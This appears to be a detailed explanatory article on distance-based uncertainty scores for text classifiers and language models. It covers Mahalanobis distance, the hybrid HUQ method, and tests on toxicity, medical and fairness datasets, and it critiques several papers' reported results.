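|---|---|---|
| At random | 90.7% (37) | 93.0% (28) |
| Softmax baseline | 94.7% (21) | 96.8% (13) |
| MD with SN, metric regulariser | 95.2% (19) | 98.5% (6) |
| Deep ensemble | 95.6% (18) | 98.2% (7) |
| Dropout in all layers, CER | 96.0% (16) | not stated |

With 80 reviews, the choice of score matters far less than using a score instead of random selection. MD with SN leaves two fewer errors than the softmax baseline and three more than dropout, while random selection leaves 18 more than MD. With 160 reviews, MD leaves about seven fewer errors than softmax. The second 80 reviews remove about 13 errors with MD and eight with softmax, which suggests that MD is better at finding the errors the classifier makes with fairly high confidence.

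These counts are small and come from one small test set. The softmax curve also comes from a classifier trained without a penalty, and the group did not plot one with CER, so some of the seven errors may be due to training rather than to the score. Real reviewers also make mistakes. If they mislabelled one pair in twenty, they would add four errors to the first batch, where the softmax baseline and dropout differ by five.

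### Entity recognition

On CoNLL-2003, MD no longer does as well as the methods that need more compute. When each word counts as a separate prediction, MD with SN has an area of 6.90 at best with ELECTRA, compared with 6.08 for the softmax baseline and 4.02 for the deep ensemble. Without SN or a penalty, MD is far worse, at 10.33, and SNGP fails, at 56.43. Dropout in all layers gets 6.04 with 20 runs, which is barely better than the baseline. Only the ensemble is clearly better.

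MD looks better when a whole sentence counts as one prediction. Its best area is then 16.92, which is better than the softmax baseline's 18.81 but worse than dropout's 15.79 and the ensemble's 13.18. The group also scored sentences differently across methods, using the highest word score for MD and the sum of the word scores for the others.

With DeBERTa, MD with SN slightly beats the baseline on single words (5.06 against 5.32), MD with CER reaches 4.78, and the ensemble reaches 3.23. The failure is therefore partly specific to ELECTRA, but for this task an ensemble is worth the extra computation with either model. One possible reason for MD's weak results is that all nine labels share one covariance matrix, and most words belong to the class "not a name" and so dominate the estimate. The group did not test this.

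### Comparisons by other researchers

Kostenok, Cherniavskii and Zaytsev (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices*, ran the group's code on BERT classifiers. None of the three worked on the 2022 study, though they have ties to Skoltech and AIRI. They measured the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, counting only the part above the classifier's own accuracy; higher is better. On the English CoLA, MD scored 0.083, dropout 0.071 and the softmax baseline 0.068, while a perfect ranking would score 0.124. MD also beat the other two methods on the Italian and Russian versions and at telling human sentences from ones written by GPT-2. MSD was about level with MD on the English and Italian data and behind it on the other two sets, so its extra computation brought little benefit here.

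The researchers' own score did better than MD on all four datasets, reaching 0.098 on the English CoLA. To compute it, they treat the network's attention weights as graphs, measure features of the graphs' shape, and train a small extra network to turn these features into a confidence score. They don't report the spread between runs, and the English test set has only 527 sentences, but softmax and MD rank in the same order as in the 2022 results.

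The evidence is stronger for unfamiliar texts. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) tested a BERT classifier trained on 20 News Groups, a collection of forum posts. Mahalanobis distance (MD) separated familiar from unfamiliar texts with a ROC AUC of 98.8 per cent, compared with 93.7 for the highest softmax probability and 99.9 for a newer score.

MD is less reliable on inputs that are only slightly unfamiliar. *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-Dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, a critical analysis on image data, shows that the score can detect an outlier only beyond a minimum distance, which depends on the number of dimensions and shrinks as the training set grows. MD did well on MRPC, which has only 3,700 training pairs, even though this finding suggests it should perform worst when labelled examples are scarce.

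### Distance scores for generated text

A model that writes a translation or an answer makes one prediction per token (a word or piece of a word) and has no classes from which to compute centres. In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) averaged the hidden vectors over each text and fitted one centre and one covariance matrix to the training set. They tested the method on translation, summarisation and question answering, mixing normal inputs with scrambled sentences, texts from other domains and texts in another language.

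MD usually detected the unusual inputs better than ensembles did, with much less computation. When an English–German translation model received French, most of the ensemble scores did worse than chance because the models were overconfident, while MD still worked. MD did slightly worse than ensembles only when an English–Russian model received French or comments from Reddit. These tests covered only unfamiliar inputs, and the group left the detection of poor outputs to future work.

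Vashurin and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance (MD) in 2025 with two language models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking of the outputs and 1 for a perfect one. They sorted the outputs into seven groups by length. MD scored between −0.48 and 0.12 and was worse than random in six of the groups. The probability that the model gives to its whole output is the closest equivalent of the softmax baseline and takes no extra computation. It scored 0.71 on the shortest outputs and 0.26 on the longest, both better than random.

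Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, including Panchenko, found the same problem with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025). They point out that the method used for classifiers does not carry over to large language models because the training data are enormous and usually secret, and because a model may perform badly on parts of the data, so a text that resembles them is not necessarily right.

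Their solution starts with the model's answers to a set of training questions, each answer rated for quality. For every layer of the network, they fit a centre and covariance matrix to the tokens of good answers only. They then measure the distance of each token in a new answer from this centre and average the distances within each layer. After compressing these averages into ten numbers, they use linear regression to predict the answer's quality from these numbers and the probability of the whole answer. A variant first subtracts each token's distance to a background dataset, so that generally unusual tokens count for less.

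With Llama, this variant had the best average rank among the methods in the main comparison. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it reached a prediction rejection ratio of 0.816, against 0.405 for the answer's probability alone. The gain was small on TriviaQA (0.702 against 0.687), and it did worse on the science questions of SciQ (0.542 against 0.582). Without the answer's probability as an input to the regression, the ratio fell to 0.504 on MMLU and 0.394 on TriviaQA, so distance works here mainly as a supplement to probability. The two main variants added between 5.3 and 7.6 per cent to the running time, compared with at least 315 per cent for leading methods that sample several answers.

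Someone must first rate a set of answers, although 200 to 500 were nearly enough on most datasets. The method's performance also depends on the kinds of question in its training data. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on other datasets, it still scored 0.681 on MMLU, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below the 0.277 achieved with the answer's probability. They advise care when using the method outside its training domain, and they did not test models with more than 9 billion parameters.

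In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) list MD and the 2025 method in their survey, but none of the 16 scores they tested on direct answers uses distance, so their comparison doesn't show how distance-based scores rank against the others. Two scores based on agreement among several sampled answers did best. Among the scores that need only one run, the answer's probability did best.

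## A combined score for ambiguous texts, 2023

Distance from the training data cannot distinguish a clear text from an ambiguous one if both are equally far from the nearest class centre. Suppose two classes have the same number of texts, centres at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a variance of 1 in each direction. The points (0, 0) and (2, 0) both have a squared Mahalanobis distance (MD) of 1 from the nearest centre, so they get the same uncertainty score. The more likely class has a probability of 0.5 at the first point and about 0.98 at the second, so the classifier will get about half of the texts wrong at the first and about one in fifty at the second.

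Toxicity detection involves many ambiguous texts. In ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, two of the toxicity datasets that Vazhentsev and colleagues used in 2023, more than 95 per cent of the hateful examples are implicit, expressing hostility without openly abusive words. To handle ambiguous texts, the group proposed hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ), which combines a distance score with the softmax baseline.

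### How HUQ works

The two scores have different scales. The softmax score lies between 0 and 1, while a squared distance can run into the hundreds, so a plain sum would mostly reflect distance. HUQ replaces each score with its rank in a reference dataset. It then uses two thresholds, δ_min for distance and δ_max for the softmax score, to choose one of three rules:

| Text | Condition | HUQ score |
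|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | Distance up to δ_min, softmax score up to δ_max | Softmax rank among the familiar reference texts only |
| Familiar and ambiguous | Distance up to δ_min, softmax score above δ_max | Softmax rank among all reference texts |
| Unfamiliar | Distance above δ_min | (1 − α) × distance rank + α × softmax rank |

With 100 reference texts, the thresholds could be set so that the ten with the smallest distances count as familiar and the five with the highest softmax scores count as ambiguous. A familiar comment that ranks 40th by softmax score among all 100 texts but fourth among the ten familiar ones is not ambiguous, so its score is 4. A familiar comment that ranks 97th by softmax score among all 100 is ambiguous, so its score is 97. An unfamiliar comment that ranks 90th by distance and 20th by softmax score gets 55 if the weight α is 0.5, and 27 if α is 0.9.

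The first rule puts familiar, clear texts at the bottom of the review queue. It also makes the combined score jump sharply, because a familiar text ranked 95th by softmax score gets at most 10, while one ranked 96th gets 96.

One of the paper's examples illustrates the second rule. The classifier labelled an openly abusive comment from the Jigsaw dataset as toxic, but the dataset labels it neutral, probably by mistake, so the prediction counts as an error. The comment's distance was higher than those of only 16 per cent of the test comments, so a moderator who relied on distance would probably have skipped it. Its softmax score was higher than those of 93 per cent of the test comments, and HUQ kept that rank.

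The thresholds often matter little. In the group's plots for ELECTRA, the best δ_min is at or near zero on ParaDetox, SST-5 and Amazon reviews. At that setting, almost no text counts as familiar, and HUQ is just a weighted average of two ranks. Vazhentsev and colleagues also find that α has the largest effect.

The group tried two other density scores in place of MD. Robust density estimation (RDE) compresses the hidden vectors into fewer dimensions and fits a separate covariance matrix to each class, using a tightly clustered subset of the examples so that outliers have little influence. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a separate bell curve to each class and adds up their densities, weighted by class size, so a low total means that the text is unfamiliar. (The paper's formula gives the density itself as the uncertainty score, which has the wrong sign.) In the example with two centres,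 DDU alone would score the coin toss at (0, 0) as a safer prediction than the point at (2, 0), because both classes contribute density at (0, 0) and the total there is nearly twice as high.

### Results on eight datasets

Besides the five toxicity datasets, the group used 20 News Groups and two review datasets with five rating levels, SST-5 and Amazon. For Twitter, it built the test set from posts that annotators strongly disagreed on. The table shows the mean area under the risk-coverage curve over five training runs (lower is better).

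| Dataset | ELECTRA: softmax | MD | HUQ-MD | BERT: softmax | MD | HUQ-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 | 21.8 | 10.4 | 9.7 |
| ToxiGen | 71.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 74.3 |
| Jigsaw | 112.1 | 101.0 | 95.1 | 72.9 | 94.0 | 70.5 |
| Twitter | 887.1 | 912.9 | 878.3 | 896.7 | 932.5 | 896.3 |
| ImplicitHate | 380.2 | 386.1 | 386.0 | 441.4 | 426.3 | 416.2 |
| 20 News Groups | 433.4 | 436.3 | 383.2 | 342.6 | 322.7 | 302.4 |
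| SST-5 | 446.1 | 458.8 | 433.8 | 495.3 | 460.7 | 464.6 |
| Amazon | 3,529 | 4,693 | 3,551 | 4,050 | 5,097 | 4,051 |

HUQ-MD beats both of its components on six datasets with each model. The paper calls these improvements significant, which is too strong. Only two of the twelve, those on 20 News Groups and SST-5 with ELECTRA, are larger than HUQ-MD's standard deviation over the five runs. With BERT on Twitter, HUQ-MD leads by 0.4 and has a standard deviation of 23. All three scores probably come from the same trained models, so the differences within each run may vary less than these figures suggest, but the paper does not report those differences.

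The largest relative gain is on 20 News Groups with ELECTRA, where the area falls from 433 to 383. Vazhentsev and colleagues report this as 13 per cent, apparently because they divide the difference by the smaller area. The usual method, dividing by the softmax baseline's area of 433, gives 11.6 per cent.

HUQ is more convincing as protection against choosing the wrong score. MD is far better than softmax on ParaDetox and far worse on Amazon, and HUQ stays close to the better score on both. With DDU and BERT on Jigsaw, the density score alone has an area of 224, compared with 73 for softmax and 74 for HUQ. HUQ's area is at most about 2 per cent above that of its better component in all 48 comparisons, which cover two models, eight datasets and three density scores. Someone with a new dataset who doesn't know whether its errors come from ambiguity or unfamiliarity would lose little by using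 HUQ.

The softmax baseline may be weaker than it needs to be. The group's classifiers used spectral normalisation, which in 2022 had made the plain softmax score much worse on CoLA. The 2023 tables do not include a softmax baseline without spectral normalisation.

The paper's example texts also show how small the benefit can be. ELECTRA misclassifies two of the three ToxiGen examples. HUQ scores these two higher than 69 and 71 per cent of the test texts, and the correctly classified one higher than 66 per cent. It therefore ranks both errors above the correct prediction, but only narrowly. The softmax baseline does the same by a wider margin, with the errors at 85 and 61 per cent and the correct prediction at 53. MD gives the correct prediction the highest score of the three.

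Deep ensembles remain competitive with HUQ. With ELECTRA, HUQ did better than the ensemble on ParaDetox, 20 News Groups and SST-5, but on ImplicitHate and Amazon only the ensemble clearly beat the softmax baseline. HUQ was also tested with three density scores, which gave it three chances to do better in each comparison.

SelectiveNet, a method from image classification, did much worse. It adds a second output to the network and trains it to accept or reject each case. Engineers have to choose in advance what share of cases to accept, and train a new model for each share. The group tested five shares on three datasets, and SelectiveNet made more errors than the softmax baseline in all 15 comparisons. When the models accepted 80 per cent of 20 News Groups, softmax left 486 errors and SelectiveNet left 794. The training itself is part of the problem, because 668 errors remained even when the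 group ignored the second output and ranked SelectiveNet's predictions by their softmax scores.

### Running cost and tuning

Vazhentsev and colleagues write that HUQ adds less than 5 per cent to the classifier's running time, but their timing table supports this for only four of the eight datasets.

| Dataset | Softmax | HUQ-MD | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 10.6 s | 11.0 s | 4% |
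| ToxiGen | 2.9 s | 3.0 s | 3% |
| Jigsaw | 43.2 s | 45.2 s | 5% (4.6) |
| Twitter | 18.4 s | 19.3 s | 5% (4.9) |
| Amazon | 77.8 s | 82.3 s | 6% |
| SST-5 | 2.9 s | 3.1 s | 7% |
| ImplicitHate | 6.9 s | 7.4 s | 7% |
| 20 News Groups | 18.6 s | 22.1 s | 19% |

The extra time on 20 News Groups may come from its 20 classes, since the program has to measure the distance to every class centre. Measuring distances takes nearly all of the extra time, and combining the ranks takes almost none. Even 19 per cent is much less than the 400 per cent that an ensemble of five adds.

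Tuning requires labelled examples, a requirement that the timing table leaves out. The group set aside 20 per cent of the training data and tried 11 values of α, five of δ_min and three of δ_max for every trained model. Trying these 165 combinations is quick because the network does not have to run again. If the labelled examples do not resemble the texts the classifier is later used on, the chosen α may be wrong.

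### Why HUQ sometimes adds nothing

On the Amazon dataset, HUQ-MD does no better than the softmax baseline with either model. The group attributes such failures to differences between the training and test data. Vazhentsev repeats this explanation in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification improved classification accuracy for ambiguous texts*, an article written with Khamadeev on AIRI's website.

To measure these differences, the group trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell from a text's hidden vector whether the text came from the training set or the test set. A high F1 score is supposed to mean that the two sets differ. Over the eight datasets, the rank correlation between this F1 score and the improvement from HUQ with DDU is about −0.8. (The paper prints 0.8, but its own figures give a negative value.)

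This is weaker evidence than it looks, because F1 also depends on the share of test texts. A classifier that always answers "training" gets an F1 of 0, while one that always answers "test" gets 0.67 if half of the texts are test texts. The next table compares the reported scores with those of a classifier that always names the larger set. The shares are calculated from the set sizes and sampling rates in the paper, which does not give the size of the Twitter test set.

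| Dataset | Share of test texts | F1 from always naming the larger set | Reported F1 | Gain from HUQ-DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 9% | 0 | 0.00 | 11.0% |
| SST-5 | 11% | 0 | 0.00 | 3.9% |
| ParaDetox | 33% | 0 | 0.02 | 4.6% |
| 20 News Groups | 40% | 0 | 0.08 | 7.2% |
| ImplicitHate | 50% | 0 or 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.02% |
| Jigsaw | 50% | 0 or 0.67 | 0.69 | 1.8% |
| Amazon | 59% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.3% |

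All seven reported scores are within 0.08 of the score for a constant guess, so they are compatible with no difference between training and test data. But the group's plots of the hidden vectors for ImplicitHate and Twitter show areas with test texts and no training texts, so the explanation may still be right for those two.

Vazhentsev and colleagues add that errors on such datasets come mainly from unfamiliar texts, which distance scores already handle well, but this can't be true of Amazon. With ELECTRA, the area for MD is a third larger than that for softmax, which is worse, and DDU does slightly worse still. Earlier in the paper, they suggest that most errors on Amazon come from ambiguity, which fits these figures much better. For example, a review can easily fall between four stars and five. The plots show that tuning chose an α of 0.9 for Amazon, so HUQ relied almost entirely on the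 softmax score and added little to it.

### Tests by other researchers

Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, tested HUQ-MD on a different kind of ambiguous task, using a multilingual BERT model trained to classify texts as simple or complex in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. HUQ-MD ranked errors consistently well, but Khallaf and Sharoff considered plain MD the most reliable score overall. The softmax baseline was competitive and required no extra computation. Rejecting the 10% of texts with the highest softmax scores raised macro F1, the average F1 over the two classes, from 0.81 to 0.85. The test is not fully independent, since Panchenko, Shelmanov and Vazhentsev commented on drafts of the paper.

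HUQ did poorly on calibration, as expected of a score built from ranks. If ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1, about half of all texts get a confidence below 0.5, even when the classifier is right 90 per cent of the time. HUQ can be used to order texts for review, but its scores are not probabilities of error.

When Khallaf and Sharoff tested texts from other sources and in new languages, distance scores became erratic, and rejecting texts by distance sometimes lowered F1. Monte Carlo dropout was more reliable. In their timings, HUQ took 5.78 seconds per test fold, against 1.60 for softmax and 21.12 for dropout with 20 runs, a less favourable result for HUQ than the group reported. The overhead of a distance score evidently depends heavily on the implementation.

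RDE and MD do badly at detecting hallucinations, or unsupported statements in generated text. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 scores on four tasks with three language models. MD was among the five worst in 10 of the 12 combinations, and RDE in seven. They suggest that a hallucinated answer need not be unusual for the model that produced it. Because the distance rank carries so little information about hallucinations, it cannot add much to a combined score.

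*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) uses distance to decide how much to trust each of two other scores for short answers from language models. Its method, Hybrid Back-Off, combines the ranks of a score from a detector trained on labelled answers and a score that needs no labels. The two ranks count about equally for the most familiar inputs. The weight of the label-free score grows with distance, and from the middle of the distance ranking onwards only that score counts. HUQ, by contrast, treats distance itself as evidence of error, an assumption that fails on datasets like Amazon.

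### Medicine and fairness

In medicine, a classifier that abstains can pass a doubtful case to a doctor. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), including Panchenko, studied this for predicting patients' deaths from hospital notes, assigning diagnostic codes, and classifying outpatient records. They also proposed a revised method, HUQ-2. Diagnostic coding is a harder setting than toxicity detection because one record can have several correct codes, so the highest class probability alone no longer sums up the model's confidence. The outpatient records are private, so that part of the work is hard for others to repeat.

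Abstention can also interact with debiasing methods, which are meant to make a classifier fairer by giving it equal true positive rates across social groups. Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023) examined these methods on two datasets in *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*. In Bios, the model predicts a person's profession from a short biography, and the groups are men and women. In Moji, it predicts whether a tweet is happy or sad, and the groups are writers of Standard American and African American English. Their version of HUQ replaced the softmax score with DeepFool, which finds the smallest change to the hidden vector that would change the label. A small change means the text is close to the boundary between two classes.

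HUQ was usually the best score on Bios, where it improved on the softmax baseline's area by more than 14 per cent for the ordinary classifier. On Moji, no score beat the softmax baseline, except after one debiasing method that had made the baseline much worse.

On test data with the same imbalances as the training data, debiasing made errors harder to detect. Two of the methods lowered accuracy on Bios by only 0.9 and 1.5 per cent but increased HUQ's risk-coverage area by more than 25 and 34 per cent. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated. The classifier was right about 90 per cent of the time, so the small losses in accuracy mean roughly 8 and 13 per cent more errors, which enlarge the area even if the ranking is equally good.

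The harm from debiasing depended largely on the test data. When Kuzmin and colleagues balanced the groups within each class of the test set, debiasing improved both accuracy and error detection on Moji, and several methods no longer did harm on Bios. Reweighting the training examples to balance groups and labels was the best compromise. On Bios, it raised the fairness score from 90.5 to 92.6 without increasing the area, even on the imbalanced test set.

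Sending uncertain cases to people can also change which classifier is fairest. On Bios, one debiased model was about as fair as the others when it answered every case, but much less fair than them and the ordinary classifier once people handled more than 15 per cent. A follow-up, *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models* (2025), presents a method that corrects only selected predictions. Selecting them with a score designed to measure bias worked better than using standard uncertainty scores.

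Vazhentsev and colleagues warn in the HUQ paper that mislabelled data, or labels that repeat stereotypes, can receive low uncertainty. If annotators regularly mark harmless posts in one dialect as toxic, the classifier learns to do the same with high confidence. New posts in that dialect then resemble the training data and lie far from the class boundary, so HUQ gives them low uncertainty and puts them at the end of the queue, where moderators are least likely to look.
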